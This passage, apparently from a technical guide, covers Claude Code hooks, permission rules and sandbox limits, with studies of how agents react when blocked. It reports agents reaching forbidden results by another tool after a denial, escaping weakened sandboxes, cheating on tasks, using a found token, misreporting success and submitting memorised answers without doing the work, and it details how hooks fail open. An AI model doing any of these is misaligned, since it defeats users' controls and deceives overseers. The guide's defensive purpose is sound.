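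Requiring tests to pass before the agent finishes is the slowest of these checks. A `Stop` hook runs the test suite and exits with code 2 if a test fails, which sends the error message to the model and keeps it working. If the tests take two minutes, they add two minutes to every attempt to finish. A test that was already failing before the agent started, or one that fails at random, can lead the agent to repair something unrelated to its task. Running the tests in the background after each edit and reporting the result later avoids this delay, but can't stop the agent from finishing.

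A hook that only writes an audit log cannot cause false blocks. A log written before each tool call includes commands that Claude Code then blocked, while a log written afterwards includes only those that succeeded. The first is more useful for investigating an incident, and the second may be better for reconstructing how the agent built a feature. A hook can also send each event to a web address instead of a file, so that a team can collect its logs in one place. *Agentic Software Engineering* recommends this for answering questions such as which session read a certain piece of data. Commands and requests can contain passwords, so the logs need protection.

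A log that covers only the editing tools misses changes the agent makes through the shell. For complete coverage, Anthropic suggests a `Stop` hook that scans the project for changed files at the end of each turn. Claude Code can also watch particular files and run a hook when any program changes one, but that hook cannot prevent the change.

Some hooks approve calls for the user, so the agent interrupts them less often. This can reduce approval fatigue if the matcher is narrow. With an empty matcher, an approving hook on `PermissionRequest` would approve every permission prompt it could, including those for shell commands and file edits.

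All these scripts run with the user's full permissions, outside the agent's sandbox. Anyone who installs a collection from the internet is trusting its author with the files the hooks are supposed to protect, so they should read the scripts first.

### Asking a model to judge

A fixed script can only check what its author can describe exactly. For vaguer rules, a hook can put the question to a language model. This one asks for commit messages that explain a change:

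```json
{
  "type": "prompt",
  "if": "Bash(git commit *)",
  "prompt": "Reject a commit whose message does not explain why the change was made. Accept any other command. $ARGUMENTS",
  "continueOnBlock": true
}
```

Claude Code replaces `$ARGUMENTS` in the prompt with the JSON that a script would have received, then sends the prompt to a Claude model, by default the one it uses for background tasks. The model replies with `"ok": true`, or with `"ok": false` and a reason. A script could check that a message has at least ten words but could hardly tell whether they explain anything.

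A prompt hook's decision is based only on the text it receives. Anthropic also offers agent hooks, in which a second agent can open files and search the code before it decides. It could check, for example, whether a new feature has any tests. The agent can take up to 50 turns, and its default time limit is 60 seconds, compared with 30 for a prompt hook. Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

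When a script blocks a tool call, the agent reads the reason and continues, but when a prompt hook blocks one, Claude Code by default ends the turn and shows the reason to the user. The `continueOnBlock` setting in the example returns the reason to the agent instead; otherwise, one doubtful judgement could halt an unattended run.

The main drawback is that the user can't be sure what the model will decide. It may accept a commit message today and reject a very similar one tomorrow, whereas a script that only examines the command gives the same answer every time, so the user can test it once and rely on the result. Small error rates also add up. A judge that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless calls would cause about two false blocks if it reviewed every call in a 200-call session. Anthropic publishes no error rates for prompt hooks. The closest figures are for auto mode's classifier, which has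 its own instructions, so a user's hook could do better or worse.

If code can check a rule, a fixed script is better than a model-judged hook because it is faster, cheaper and easier to test. If a rule needs open-ended judgement, the realistic alternative to a model-judged hook is a line in CLAUDE.md. The hook has an advantage over that line because its model evaluates one question at a time and has no task of its own to finish. The user can limit the cost by running the hook only on a few important commands, as the `if` condition does above.

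Anthropic describes hooks as deterministic because the harness runs them every time, without leaving the choice to the model. The handbook *Agentic Software Engineering* says they are not deterministic and advises against using them for mandatory policies, because by default the action goes ahead if a hook crashes or times out. These claims are compatible, since a hook can run every time and still fail before the harness receives its decision.

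### Why a hard deny belongs in a permission rule

Anthropic calls the `if` condition best-effort and advises users to rely on permission rules for anything that Claude Code must always allow or deny. The condition is mainly meant to save time by not starting a script for commands that don't concern it. To apply the condition, Claude Code must work out from the text which commands a line will run, and shell commands can be too complex for that.

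Claude Code runs the hook when it is unsure whether a command matches the `if` condition. With the condition `Bash(git *)`, it finds the second command in `npm test && git push` and runs the script. With `Bash(git push *)`, it also runs the script for `echo $(date)`, which only prints the date, because the line contains a command inside another command. A script that relies on the condition and blocks every command it receives would therefore block harmless ones. The script has to examine the command itself, as the Python example does, and use the condition only to reduce how often it runs.

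Starting a hook too often is safer than starting it too rarely, but a hook can still fail in more ways than a deny rule. The matcher has to name the right tool, the script has to start, and the script's pattern has to match the command. A deny rule needs only a correct pattern, which the harness itself checks against the command.

Deny rules also apply in some cases without a tool call. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents directly into the prompt. No `PreToolUse` hook runs, not even one that guards the `Read` tool, but a `Read` deny rule for that path still blocks the insertion. A user who wants to keep `.env` away from the model therefore needs the deny rule, even if a hook already stops the agent from reading the file.

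The *Claude Code Hooks FAQ* claims that the model cannot bypass a hook. That is true of the particular call that the hook blocks, but a hook that matches command text leaves the same kind of gaps as a deny-list.

For the JavaScript package, it makes sense to deny access to `.env` with a permission rule and leave the release decision to a hook. The file should always be off limits, so a pattern is enough to protect it, but only a script can look up the record of whether the developer has approved a release.

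## Hooks that fail without stopping the action

The release hook protects the package only while its script works. A broken check fails open if the action goes ahead anyway and fails closed if the action is stopped. Script hooks in Claude Code normally fail open, so the agent can continue after a missing file, a crash, malformed output or a timeout.

### A mistyped path

Suppose the developer saves the release check as `.claude/hooks/check-release.sh` but types `.claude/hook/check-release.sh` in the settings file. The settings are still valid, and the `/hooks` menu lists the hook. The agent then requests `npm publish`.

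1. Claude Code sees that the matcher fits and has the shell run the script.
2. The shell finds no file at that path and exits with code 127.
3. Claude Code blocks only on code 2 or a valid JSON decision, so it treats the result as a non-blocking error and shows the user a notice:

```text
Failed with non-blocking status code: /bin/sh: /home/ana/shop/.claude/hook/check-release.sh: No such file or directory
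```

4. The command continues as if there were no hook.

The permission rules and mode still apply. In manual mode the developer gets the usual prompt, but in `bypassPermissions` mode the package may be public before anyone reads the notice. Anthropic advises users to watch for this notice the first time a new hook runs.

A hook script that crashes doesn't stop the action, and neither does one that exits with code 1 to refuse a call. Most command-line programs report failure with code 1, so using it here is an easy mistake.

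The Python hook against `rm -rf` in the previous section behaves less predictably. Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script, so a mistyped path blocks every command that triggers the hook. If Python finds the script but the script crashes, the exit code is 1 and the command runs.

A hook script that hangs delays the agent but doesn't block its action. By default, Claude Code waits ten minutes for the script, then discards any output and lets the tool call continue.

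Some faults don't even produce a notice. Claude Code ignores a JSON denial if other text comes before it, such as a greeting from the user's shell profile. It also ignores a decision in the wrong part of the JSON object. In both cases the script exits with code 0, so it looks like a hook that didn't try to block the action. These faults appear only in the debug log. A script that blocks the action with exit code 2 avoids both problems.

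Prompt hooks, which use a model to judge actions, have had a similar fault. They allowed actions they should have blocked when the user had worded them as instructions, such as "Block commands that…". Anthropic fixed this on October 8, 2026.

### Making a broken hook block

The same day, Anthropic added a setting called `onFailure`, which requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. The developer could add it to the release hook like this:

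```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "if": "Bash(npm publish *)",
  "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-release.sh",
  "args": [],
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

If the script is missing, Claude Code now refuses to publish, and the error says that it is blocking because of this setting. The setting works for hooks that run a command or call a web address. It covers the faults that Claude Code can recognise:

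| Fault before a tool call | Default result | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The script is missing or can't start | Call continues | Blocks |
| The script exits with code 1 and prints no decision | Call continues | Blocks |
| The script prints malformed JSON | Call continues | Blocks |
| The hook reaches its time limit | Call continues | Blocks |
| A web address returns an error or doesn't respond | Call continues | Blocks |
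| Other text comes before a JSON denial, with exit code 0 | Call continues | Call continues |
| The matcher doesn't fit the tool | Call continues | Call continues |

In the last two rows, the action still goes ahead because Claude Code doesn't count either case as a failure. It accepts plain text from a working hook, and it never starts a hook whose matcher doesn't fit.

The setting also makes Claude Code stricter about exit codes. Normally, a script that prints a valid approval and then exits with code 1 still approves the call. When it is set to `"block"`, Claude Code counts that run as a failure and refuses the call.

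The setting has no effect on `Stop` hooks, or on hooks that run when a subagent finishes, a task is marked complete, or a member of an agent team goes idle. A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of the work. Blocking one of these events sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic reasons that the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. So if a `Stop` hook that requires passing tests breaks, the agent can finish without passing them. A team that can't accept this could run the tests in a hook on `git commit`, where the setting does work. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because the agent doesn't wait for them.

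On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a program that provides a Unix-style shell, some broken hooks block the tool call even when `onFailure` isn't set. The same hooks fail open once Git Bash is installed. A team that shares hooks across machines should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

### When blocking is worth the interruptions

Failing closed protects against the rare dangerous call that arrives while the hook is broken, but it also stops all the harmless ones. Let *f* be the chance that the hook fails on a given call, *d* the number of dangerous calls that trigger it and *n* the number of harmless ones. If a dangerous call that gets through costs *D* and an unnecessary block costs *c*, then

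*expected cost of failing open = f × d × D*

*expected cost of failing closed = f × n × c*.

The failure rate *f* appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which option does less harm. Failing closed is better when *D ÷ c* is greater than *n ÷ d*. If a hook sees a thousand harmless calls for each dangerous one, failing closed is better when an accident does more harm than a thousand interruptions.

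Failing closed suits a narrow hook better than a broad one. If a hook on `npm publish` breaks and fails closed, it blocks little besides releases, and an unwanted release is hard to reverse. A hook on every shell command that fails the same way stops the agent from running tests or searching files. Failing open makes sense for a hook that only formats code, since somebody can format the file later.

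The formula leaves out how long a fault lasts. A developer whose hook fails closed will notice the first blocked command and can repair the script, whereas a hook that fails open may stay broken unnoticed for weeks. This favours failing closed when somebody is present. During an overnight run, nobody is there to repair the hook, so one missing file could waste the whole run.

A broken hook can also block the commands needed to repair it. Suppose a user's personal settings contain a hook on all shell commands, but the hook's script is in the project's repository. If the agent switches to an older version of the project that lacks the script, the hook then blocks every shell command, including the one that would switch back. The user has to fix this in their own terminal.

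Repeated false blocks also tempt people to turn the protection off. Claude Code can't disable one hook while keeping it in the settings, but `disableAllHooks` turns off all of a user's hooks. Someone annoyed by a faulty style check could disable the release hook along with it.

Claude Code's default response to a hook failure depends on the type of hook. Since October 14, it has blocked an action if it can't pass the action to a hook that a plugin runs inside Claude Code itself, or can't receive that hook's answer. If an ordinary hook script fails, the action still goes ahead unless the user has set `onFailure` or is on a Windows machine without Git Bash.

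### A hook that crashed on every call

*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that studies an existing web application and prepares a specification, tests and hooks for a separate agent to use in rebuilding it. Fawcett added one hook after a weaker model read a rule to build only what a failing test called for, but created six untested pages anyway. The hook was supposed to block writes to files that had no test, and the September 2026 version of the paper called the result an "unbypassable constraint".

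A correction in October withdrew that claim. The hook's script had crashed on every call, exiting with an error that does not block the action. No released copy of the tool enforced the rule until Fawcett repaired the script on September 22. Every block reported in the paper came from separate hooks written for the experiments. Fawcett now says the phrase "mechanically enforced" was wrong, including in the paper's title.

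Fawcett was more careful about evidence than most hook authors would be. The paper compares agents' own reports with an automatic log and the files on disk, which exposed several false reports. Fawcett also simulated the rule on the eight pages from the earlier run, and it blocked the six untested pages and allowed the two tested ones. But none of the paper's checks showed the hook that users received blocking anything.

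Ordinary use doesn't reveal this kind of fault, because a working hook blocks nothing when the agent behaves well, and a dead hook blocks nothing at all. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a hook is dead, and that the agent attempts the forbidden action in 1% of sessions. After 50 sessions without a block,

*P(dead) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.16*.

Fifty quiet sessions have barely changed the estimate. One deliberate attempt would settle the question for that kind of call.

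If a working hook never blocks anything, that is only weak evidence that the agent is showing restraint. In three of Fawcett's trials, the experimental hook was running and 19 page files were off limits, and the agents never tried to write to any of them. But the agents only had to pass tests of the application's server functions, so they had no reason to touch the pages.

Fawcett later added a heartbeat, a small file in which a hook records the time and how many times it has run. In three trials with Claude Haiku, Fawcett checked for the file every 20 seconds, but it never appeared. The agents in these trials were subagents, and Claude Code applies the main session's hooks to a subagent, not the hooks in the folder where the subagent is working. The trials had therefore tested only the written specification.

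The heartbeat came from a different hook, which ran the tests after each edit, so it could not have exposed the crash. For a log entry to be useful evidence, the blocking script itself should write it after reaching its decision.

### Changes that the hook never sees

A hook can work correctly and still miss an action because the agent used a different tool. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, from October 2026, the developer Markus Eisele describes a hook for IBM's Bob Shell that was meant to confine edits to a project's source code and tests. The agent made the requested change, and the test passed. When Eisele looked through the tool calls, he found that neither of the agent's two edits had gone through the check. The hook covered the tool that writes whole files, but the agent had used one that applies patches.

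The agent had chosen another ordinary way to change a file and wasn't evading the hook. Both edits were in folders where it was allowed to work.

Eisele widened the matcher to four editing tools, and the hook then blocked an edit that it should have allowed. The script looked for the details of the tool call in the field named in the documentation, but they weren't there. Eisele fixed this by having the script accept several field names. This fault was obvious at the first attempt because the hook failed closed, but Eisele would have missed the earlier fault in the matcher without reading the session record.

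Fawcett measured a similar gap by telling an agent to make changes that an experimental hook prohibited. The hook blocked both attempts that used the editing tools but neither of the two that used the shell. Fawcett suggests making the protected files read-only in the operating system instead of matching the text of shell commands. This restriction applies to every tool, although a program running under the user's account could lift it.

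A hook's coverage can also depend on the agent's version or where it runs. Before version 2.1.314, a Claude Code hook on `Bash` did not run for shell commands that the agent started through another tool, Monitor. Cloud sessions don't read the personal settings file on the user's computer, so a hook that works locally may be absent when the same user starts a cloud task.

### Testing a hook

A successful hook in Claude Code normally displays nothing, so a user has to test it. The `rm -rf` hook from the previous section is a convenient example.

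1. **Run the script by hand.** Besides the agent's everyday commands, try a call that the script should block, and check the exit code each time. This tests the script's logic, but not whether Claude Code can find and start it.

2. **Trigger a known block in a real session.** Create an empty folder and ask the agent to delete it with `rm -rf`. The folder should still exist afterwards, and the error should contain the hook's own message. Without that message, a permission rule or the model's own reluctance may have stopped the deletion.

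3. **Break the script on purpose.** Rename it and repeat the request, then restore the name and add a line that makes the script exit with code 1. Test both faults, since a Python hook may block in the first case and let the command run in the second. If the hook has `onFailure: "block"`, the folder should survive both times.

4. **Compare the log with the files.** For a hook that guards files, have the script log each call it checks. Ask the agent to change a disposable file with each of its editing tools and then with a shell command. Any changed file without a log entry reached the disk by a route that the hook doesn't cover. `git status` lists most changed files, but not those that Git ignores, which in many projects include `.env`, so compare these with a saved copy.

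The second and fourth steps are worth repeating after an update, on a new machine, or when the agent gains a new tool. Looking at the disk is more reliable than asking the agent what it did. In one of Fawcett's trials, an agent denied having written its files in a single batch, but their timestamps showed that it had created all 15 within 69 seconds.

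## What agents do when blocked

When a hook or permission rule blocks a tool call, the agent still has an unfinished task and usually several other tools. The model receives the denial as the result of its call and chooses another step, which the hook or rule may not cover.

### Possible responses

Suppose the developer with the JavaScript package asks the agent to get a new version out, and the release hook blocks `npm publish` because it finds no approval on record. The agent could respond in five ways:

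| Response | In the release example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | It says that the hook blocked the release, and why | The developer decides what to do |
| Ask | It asks whether the developer approves the release | The developer decides, and the agent can then continue |
| Take a permitted route | It builds and tests the package, and leaves the release to the developer | The work advances within the rules |
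| Repeat the request | It sends the same command again | The hook blocks it again, at some cost in time and money |
| Reach the forbidden result another way | The package appears on the registry without approval | The control has failed |

Whether a blocked agent may try another method depends on what the user meant to forbid. When the hook tested by Sharma and colleagues blocked an outdated package version, the agent was supposed to try again with a newer one. The release hook, by contrast, is meant to prevent a release by any method. A denial often describes only the blocked call, so the model has to infer which kind of ban applies. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that a denial should apply to the call's effect as well as the call itself.

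### Why a denial can look like a fault

Coding agents constantly run into errors, such as a missing program or a download server that is down, and a good agent finds another way. Training can reinforce this habit. If a model is rewarded only for finishing the task, it gets full reward for getting past an obstacle and none for stopping, whether the obstacle is a broken server or somebody's rule. Lian and colleagues point to an error-recovery benchmark that includes access errors and counts switching to an equivalent tool as the correct response. Switching is right when a tool has failed, but wrong when a rule forbids the action. It is unclear how much of agents' behaviour comes from such incentives, and vendors can also train models to stop and ask.

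Harnesses make it harder for a model to tell a denial from an ordinary tool error. Lian and colleagues examined the source code of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and an OpenAI toolkit for building agents, and found that both reach the model as the same kind of message, so the model can recognize a denial only by its wording.

To measure the effect of the wording, they built 43 scenarios, such as sharing a file or changing access rights, in which the first tool fails and another tool could produce the same result. The request and the tools stayed the same while the error message changed. In some runs, the message also carried a recovery hint, a sentence of the kind that tool developers add to help agents past faults, which named the other tool. The table gives the results for nine low-cost models on the 35 everyday requests:

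| What the error message contained | Runs in which the agent used the other tool, lowest to highest model | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A denial | 3% to 30% | Stop |
| A technical fault | 17% to 67% | Use the other tool |
| No reason | 21% to 74% | Unclear |
| A denial and a recovery hint | 3% to 100% | Stop |
| A technical fault and a recovery hint | 43% to 99% | Use the other tool |

Without a hint, every model switched tools less often after a denial than after a fault, so the models responded to the stated reason for a failure. They treated a failure with no stated reason much like a fault. With a hint, seven of the nine models lost most of this restraint and reached the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. The other two mostly ignored the hint after a denial, but they also recovered less often from real faults.

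The models were not more careful when the consequences were more serious. Across all nine models, agents given a hint got past 62% of denials of high-risk actions, such as exporting customer records, and 48% of denials of low-risk ones.

The same thing happened in a smaller test with real software, where a policy barred the agent from putting a customer file in a folder shared with an outside company. GPT-4o mini obeyed the denial in all ten runs without a hint. When given a hint that named a tool, it put the file in the shared folder in nine of ten runs, but never used that tool. The researchers conclude that the model learned from the hint that the goal was still within reach, and found its own route.

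These rates may not carry over to the models that most people use for programming. The nine models tested were cheap, three of them ran with reasoning switched off, and most of the tools were simulated. The comparisons between messages are more reliable than the rates because only the message differed.

### Writing the denial

A hook's message should say what to do next, as the tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest, but it matters where that step leads. "Use the latest version" leads to a result the user wants. For the release hook, the next step should lead back to the developer:

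```text
Publishing needs the developer's approval, and none is on record.
Do not publish this version. Tell the developer it is ready and wait.
```

The second line forbids the result as well as the command. Many published messages instead point the agent to another way of continuing. Lian and colleagues found this in 53 of 84 blocking rules written for a Claude Code plugin. Most of this advice is harmless, such as a suggestion to edit a template instead of a file of passwords, but some of it appears in rules that block an action for security reasons.

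On four models, removing the hint from denials, with no other change, cut the rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18% and hardly affected recovery from faults. The rate fell to zero in the tested scenarios when the harness also recorded each denied effect and blocked later calls that would produce it. Written rules in the system prompt worked less well than either change.

A denial message can also contain too little information. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes cases in which Codex refused to delete files even though the user had explicitly told it to. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", which didn't name the rule. The user had turned approval requests off, so they couldn't approve the deletion either. A denial like this leaves both the agent and the user without a legitimate next step.

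### Coding agents under strict limits

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied stronger agents under limits that they could not get around. They took 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, and gave each the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system administration problems. Each combination tried every task three times under each of three policies:

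- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, full network access and a writable disk.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network and disk still open.
- **Strict:** the agent also has a mostly read-only disk and no way to regain administrator rights, and its network access covers only a fixed list of 205 domains and the vendor's own servers.

The operating system and a network proxy enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent found out through ordinary errors, such as a refused connection.

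Under the strict policy, agents ran into a limit in 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records, or about a third. The network limit accounted for most of the denials:

| Limit | Trials with at least one denial | Denials | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Read-only files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The denials were very uneven. Five tasks produced about half of them, and one trial alone had 171 network denials.

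Agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 tasks that an agent could still solve within the strict policy, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs. The success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Davidovich and colleagues defined an early stop by how soon the run ended, so the early-stop rate doesn't show how many agents reported the obstacle. An agent that tried for an hour and then explained what had stopped it would count as having produced a wrong solution. The runs were unattended, so no user could answer questions.

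The effect of these limits varied by model. Grok 4.5's success rate across all 89 tasks fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. With three trials per task, small differences between models mean little, and vendors have since released newer models.

### Persistence is not evasion

An agent is persistent if it keeps trying after a denial. It evades a control if it gets a result it had reason to know was off limits. *Permission Denied* measured a lot of persistence but did not test for evasion.

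About 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same trial. Many of these may not have been the model's decision, because package installers often retry failed downloads automatically. The records don't show which retries were deliberate.

Agents never retried after an error that looked final, such as a notice that the disk was read-only. They did keep retrying after refused connections, perhaps because those look more like a temporary fault. The limits differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that a denial should say plainly that retrying won't help.

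Agents also looked for other routes. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each under the strict policy, with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, and read all 200 records. The typical run cost about three times as much as without limits. The extra cost almost always came from the agent abandoning the blocked path and rebuilding what it needed from sources it could still reach. The limits held throughout, so the routes the paper calls workarounds were permitted. The agent succeeded as often as without limits on one task, in 84% of runs, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

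One task required the agent to download a dataset and count the units of text in it. The policy blocked the download, but 13 trials still passed because the agent submitted exactly the expected number. In the trial the paper describes, the agent had neither obtained the data nor counted anything. It may have memorised the answer from its training data. A user would receive a confident answer and never learn that the work had not been done, which is worse than being told that the download was blocked.

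### Current rates of misbehaviour

In late 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the numbers. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in real work is harder to predict from these results.

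The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

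| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

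The 3.1% and 4.1% results can't be combined into one ranking, because one test covered leaving a faulty sandbox and the other covered several kinds of cheating. The results aren't comparable although Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Neither figure is the rate at which agents defeat users' hooks. That rate depends on three things:

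*P(defeat) = P(the hook blocks something) × P(the agent then tries another way) × P(no control covers that way)*

To take invented numbers, if a hook blocks an action in 2% of sessions, and the agent looks for a workaround in 10% of those and finds one half the time, it gets around the hook in one session in a thousand. The real rates would depend on the user's tasks, wording and other controls. Anthropic's test supplied an opening by weakening the sandbox, and Gray Swan's scenarios don't necessarily involve a denial. Both give some evidence of a model's inclination to cut corners, which affects how often a blocked agent looks for a workaround, but neither measures that rate for a particular project.

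The denials without a hint in the study by Lian and colleagues come closer. Another way was always available, and agents took it in 3% to 30% of runs, though the study used cheaper models. In Dhuri's experiment, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind a gate.

### Ten attempts against one check

Even a good check becomes less reliable when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a hook catches 95% of distinct attempts at a forbidden action. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

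*P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*.

For one attempt this is 5%. For ten it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and for fifty about 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that one gets through. A fixed script that examines only the command returns the same result for the same request, so ten identical requests are no more likely to get through than one. In *Permission Denied*, affected trials had 10.5 network denials on average, but only about four of those were first attempts at a destination. With a hook that blocks 95% of attempts, four distinct attempts would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one through.

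However, a model reads each denial and can choose its next attempt accordingly, so later attempts are less like the ones the hook's author had in mind. If the hook caught 95% of first attempts but only 80% of later ones, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be

*1 − 0.95 × 0.80⁹ ≈ 87%*.

Agents that work together can also learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents may therefore learn what to try from a teammate's rejected attempt. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator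 METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The 40% is therefore an illustration of why a catch rate per attempt can be misleading, not a forecast. One remedy is to allow fewer attempts. A prompt hook in Claude Code does this by default, since a block ends the agent's turn. Ending the turn would be a nuisance for a style check, but it suits a release.

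### Limits at the resource

A hook on one tool prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to do it, which is why OpenAI calls Codex's pre-tool-call hook a guardrail. In the May 2026 version, the hook also missed some shell commands and all web searches. That version didn't support hooks that asked the user for approval. If a hook tried to ask, Codex reported an error and let the call continue, so a release hook copied from Claude Code could have let a release proceed without the developer's approval.

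An agent can take a route that a control doesn't cover without first being denied. In the real-software test by Lian and colleagues, the policy covered only one of the tools that could put a file in the shared folder. GPT-5.4 nano went straight to an uncovered tool in 15 of 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 6 of 20. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes a similar accident in ordinary use, where an agent loaded its rules only when it opened files with a particular tool. When it edited through the shell, the rules didn't load, and a corrupted file ended up in the backups.

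Whoever writes a hook has to foresee the requests that could cause harm. A limit at the resource, meaning the file, server or account that needs protection, requires much less foresight because every route has to pass through it. There are three common kinds:

- **Sandbox.** Its limits apply whichever command makes the attempt. OpenAI runs Codex in one internally, with approved network destinations, blocked ones and a request for approval when the agent wants to reach an unfamiliar domain.
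- **Narrow credentials.** The developer gives the agent a registry login that can download packages but not publish them. The registry then refuses a release however the agent words the command. A database account that can only read works in the same way.
- **Server-side branch protection.** Services such as GitHub can refuse changes to a project's main line of code until another person has reviewed them. The server makes the decision, so it doesn't matter which tool on the developer's machine sent the change.

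Each still needs careful setup. A read-only login does little good if the project folder also contains a more powerful one. In Dhuri's experiment, an agent used a token it had found there. Branch protection fails if the agent's account is allowed to switch it off. A sandbox may not cover outside tools that the user has connected.

These limits also block legitimate work. Seven of the 89 tasks in *Permission Denied* became impossible under the strict policy, and another 32 needed a different solution from the official one. The study measured how much the limits reduced performance, but not how much harm they would prevent.

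Resource limits and hooks work well together because they do different jobs. For the JavaScript package, the developer can keep the publishing login out of the agent's reach and leave the hook in place to tell the agent what to do instead. If the hook breaks or misses a publish request, the registry still rejects it. With this setup, the developer has to publish by hand, which takes about a minute per release.

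Limits need testing just as hooks do. Before each trial, Davidovich and colleagues checked that every restriction blocked what it should and that permitted actions still worked, and they discarded the trial if a check failed. A user can run a simpler check from inside the sandbox by trying to write a test file outside the allowed folders and to reach a website that is not on the allowed list.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

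A hook is made of files: a settings entry, a script and whatever the script reads. An agent that can edit these files can change the hook's decisions, even by accident, such as when it tidies up a configuration folder or "fixes" a check that keeps failing.

The safest place for all of these files is a folder that the agent's sandbox lets it read but not change. Claude Code runs hooks outside that sandbox, so the scripts still work. The release hook's approval record needs the same protection as its script, since only the developer should be able to create the record. A team that keeps its hooks in the repository can require a review of changes to the shared copy, but each developer's local copy needs its own protection.

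Codex skips an altered hook until the user has reviewed it, so the hook provides no protection in the meantime. According to OpenAI, Codex prints a warning at startup, which the user can treat as a sign that a control is off. OpenAI describes the user's trust as applying to the hook's definition, so it is prudent to protect the script file separately.

Records of what the agent did should also be kept where it cannot reach them. OpenAI can send Codex's approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests to a central log. It is useful to search that log for a denial followed by a successful call that produced the same result, because the agent may not report this itself. In all nine runs in which GPT-4o mini put the customer file in the shared folder after a denial, its closing message reported success without mentioning that the policy had forbidden the action.

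## Turning written rules into automatic checks

Permission rules can express few of the rules developers write for agents. Many of the others need a program that checks the agent's work, which a developer or a language model has to write. Turning a written rule into such a program takes five steps, and a mistake in any of them can produce a program that checks a different rule from the one the author intended.

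### One rule, five steps

The web framework Django asks contributors to write commit subject lines in the past tense and end them with a period. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a program for a benchmark of how well agents follow projects' written policies.

1. **Find the rule.** The sentence contains two requirements, one about tense and one about punctuation. Dang and colleagues keep the original wording with each rule, along with any exceptions in the surrounding text.
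2. **Decide what would show a violation.** The evidence is the subject line of each commit the agent made. If it made none, the rule doesn't apply, and the check shouldn't count the run as compliant.
3. **Write the test.** Finding a period is easy, but no short rule identifies English tense. The check therefore looks at the leading verb and accepts it if it ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms.
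4. **Choose when it runs.** The benchmark grades a run after it has ended. To stop a bad commit, the test has to run earlier, for instance in Git's `commit-msg` hook, which receives the message before Git saves the commit.
5. **Tell the agent what to fix.** The message should name the requirement that failed and show what a correct line looks like.

This shortened version works as a `commit-msg` hook:

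```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import re, sys

IRREGULAR = {"made", "took", "began", "kept", "wrote"}  # and so on

subject = open(sys.argv[1]).readline().strip()
words = re.sub(r"^Fixed #\d+ -- ", "", subject).split()
verb = words[0].lower() if words else ""

problems = []
if not subject.endswith("."):
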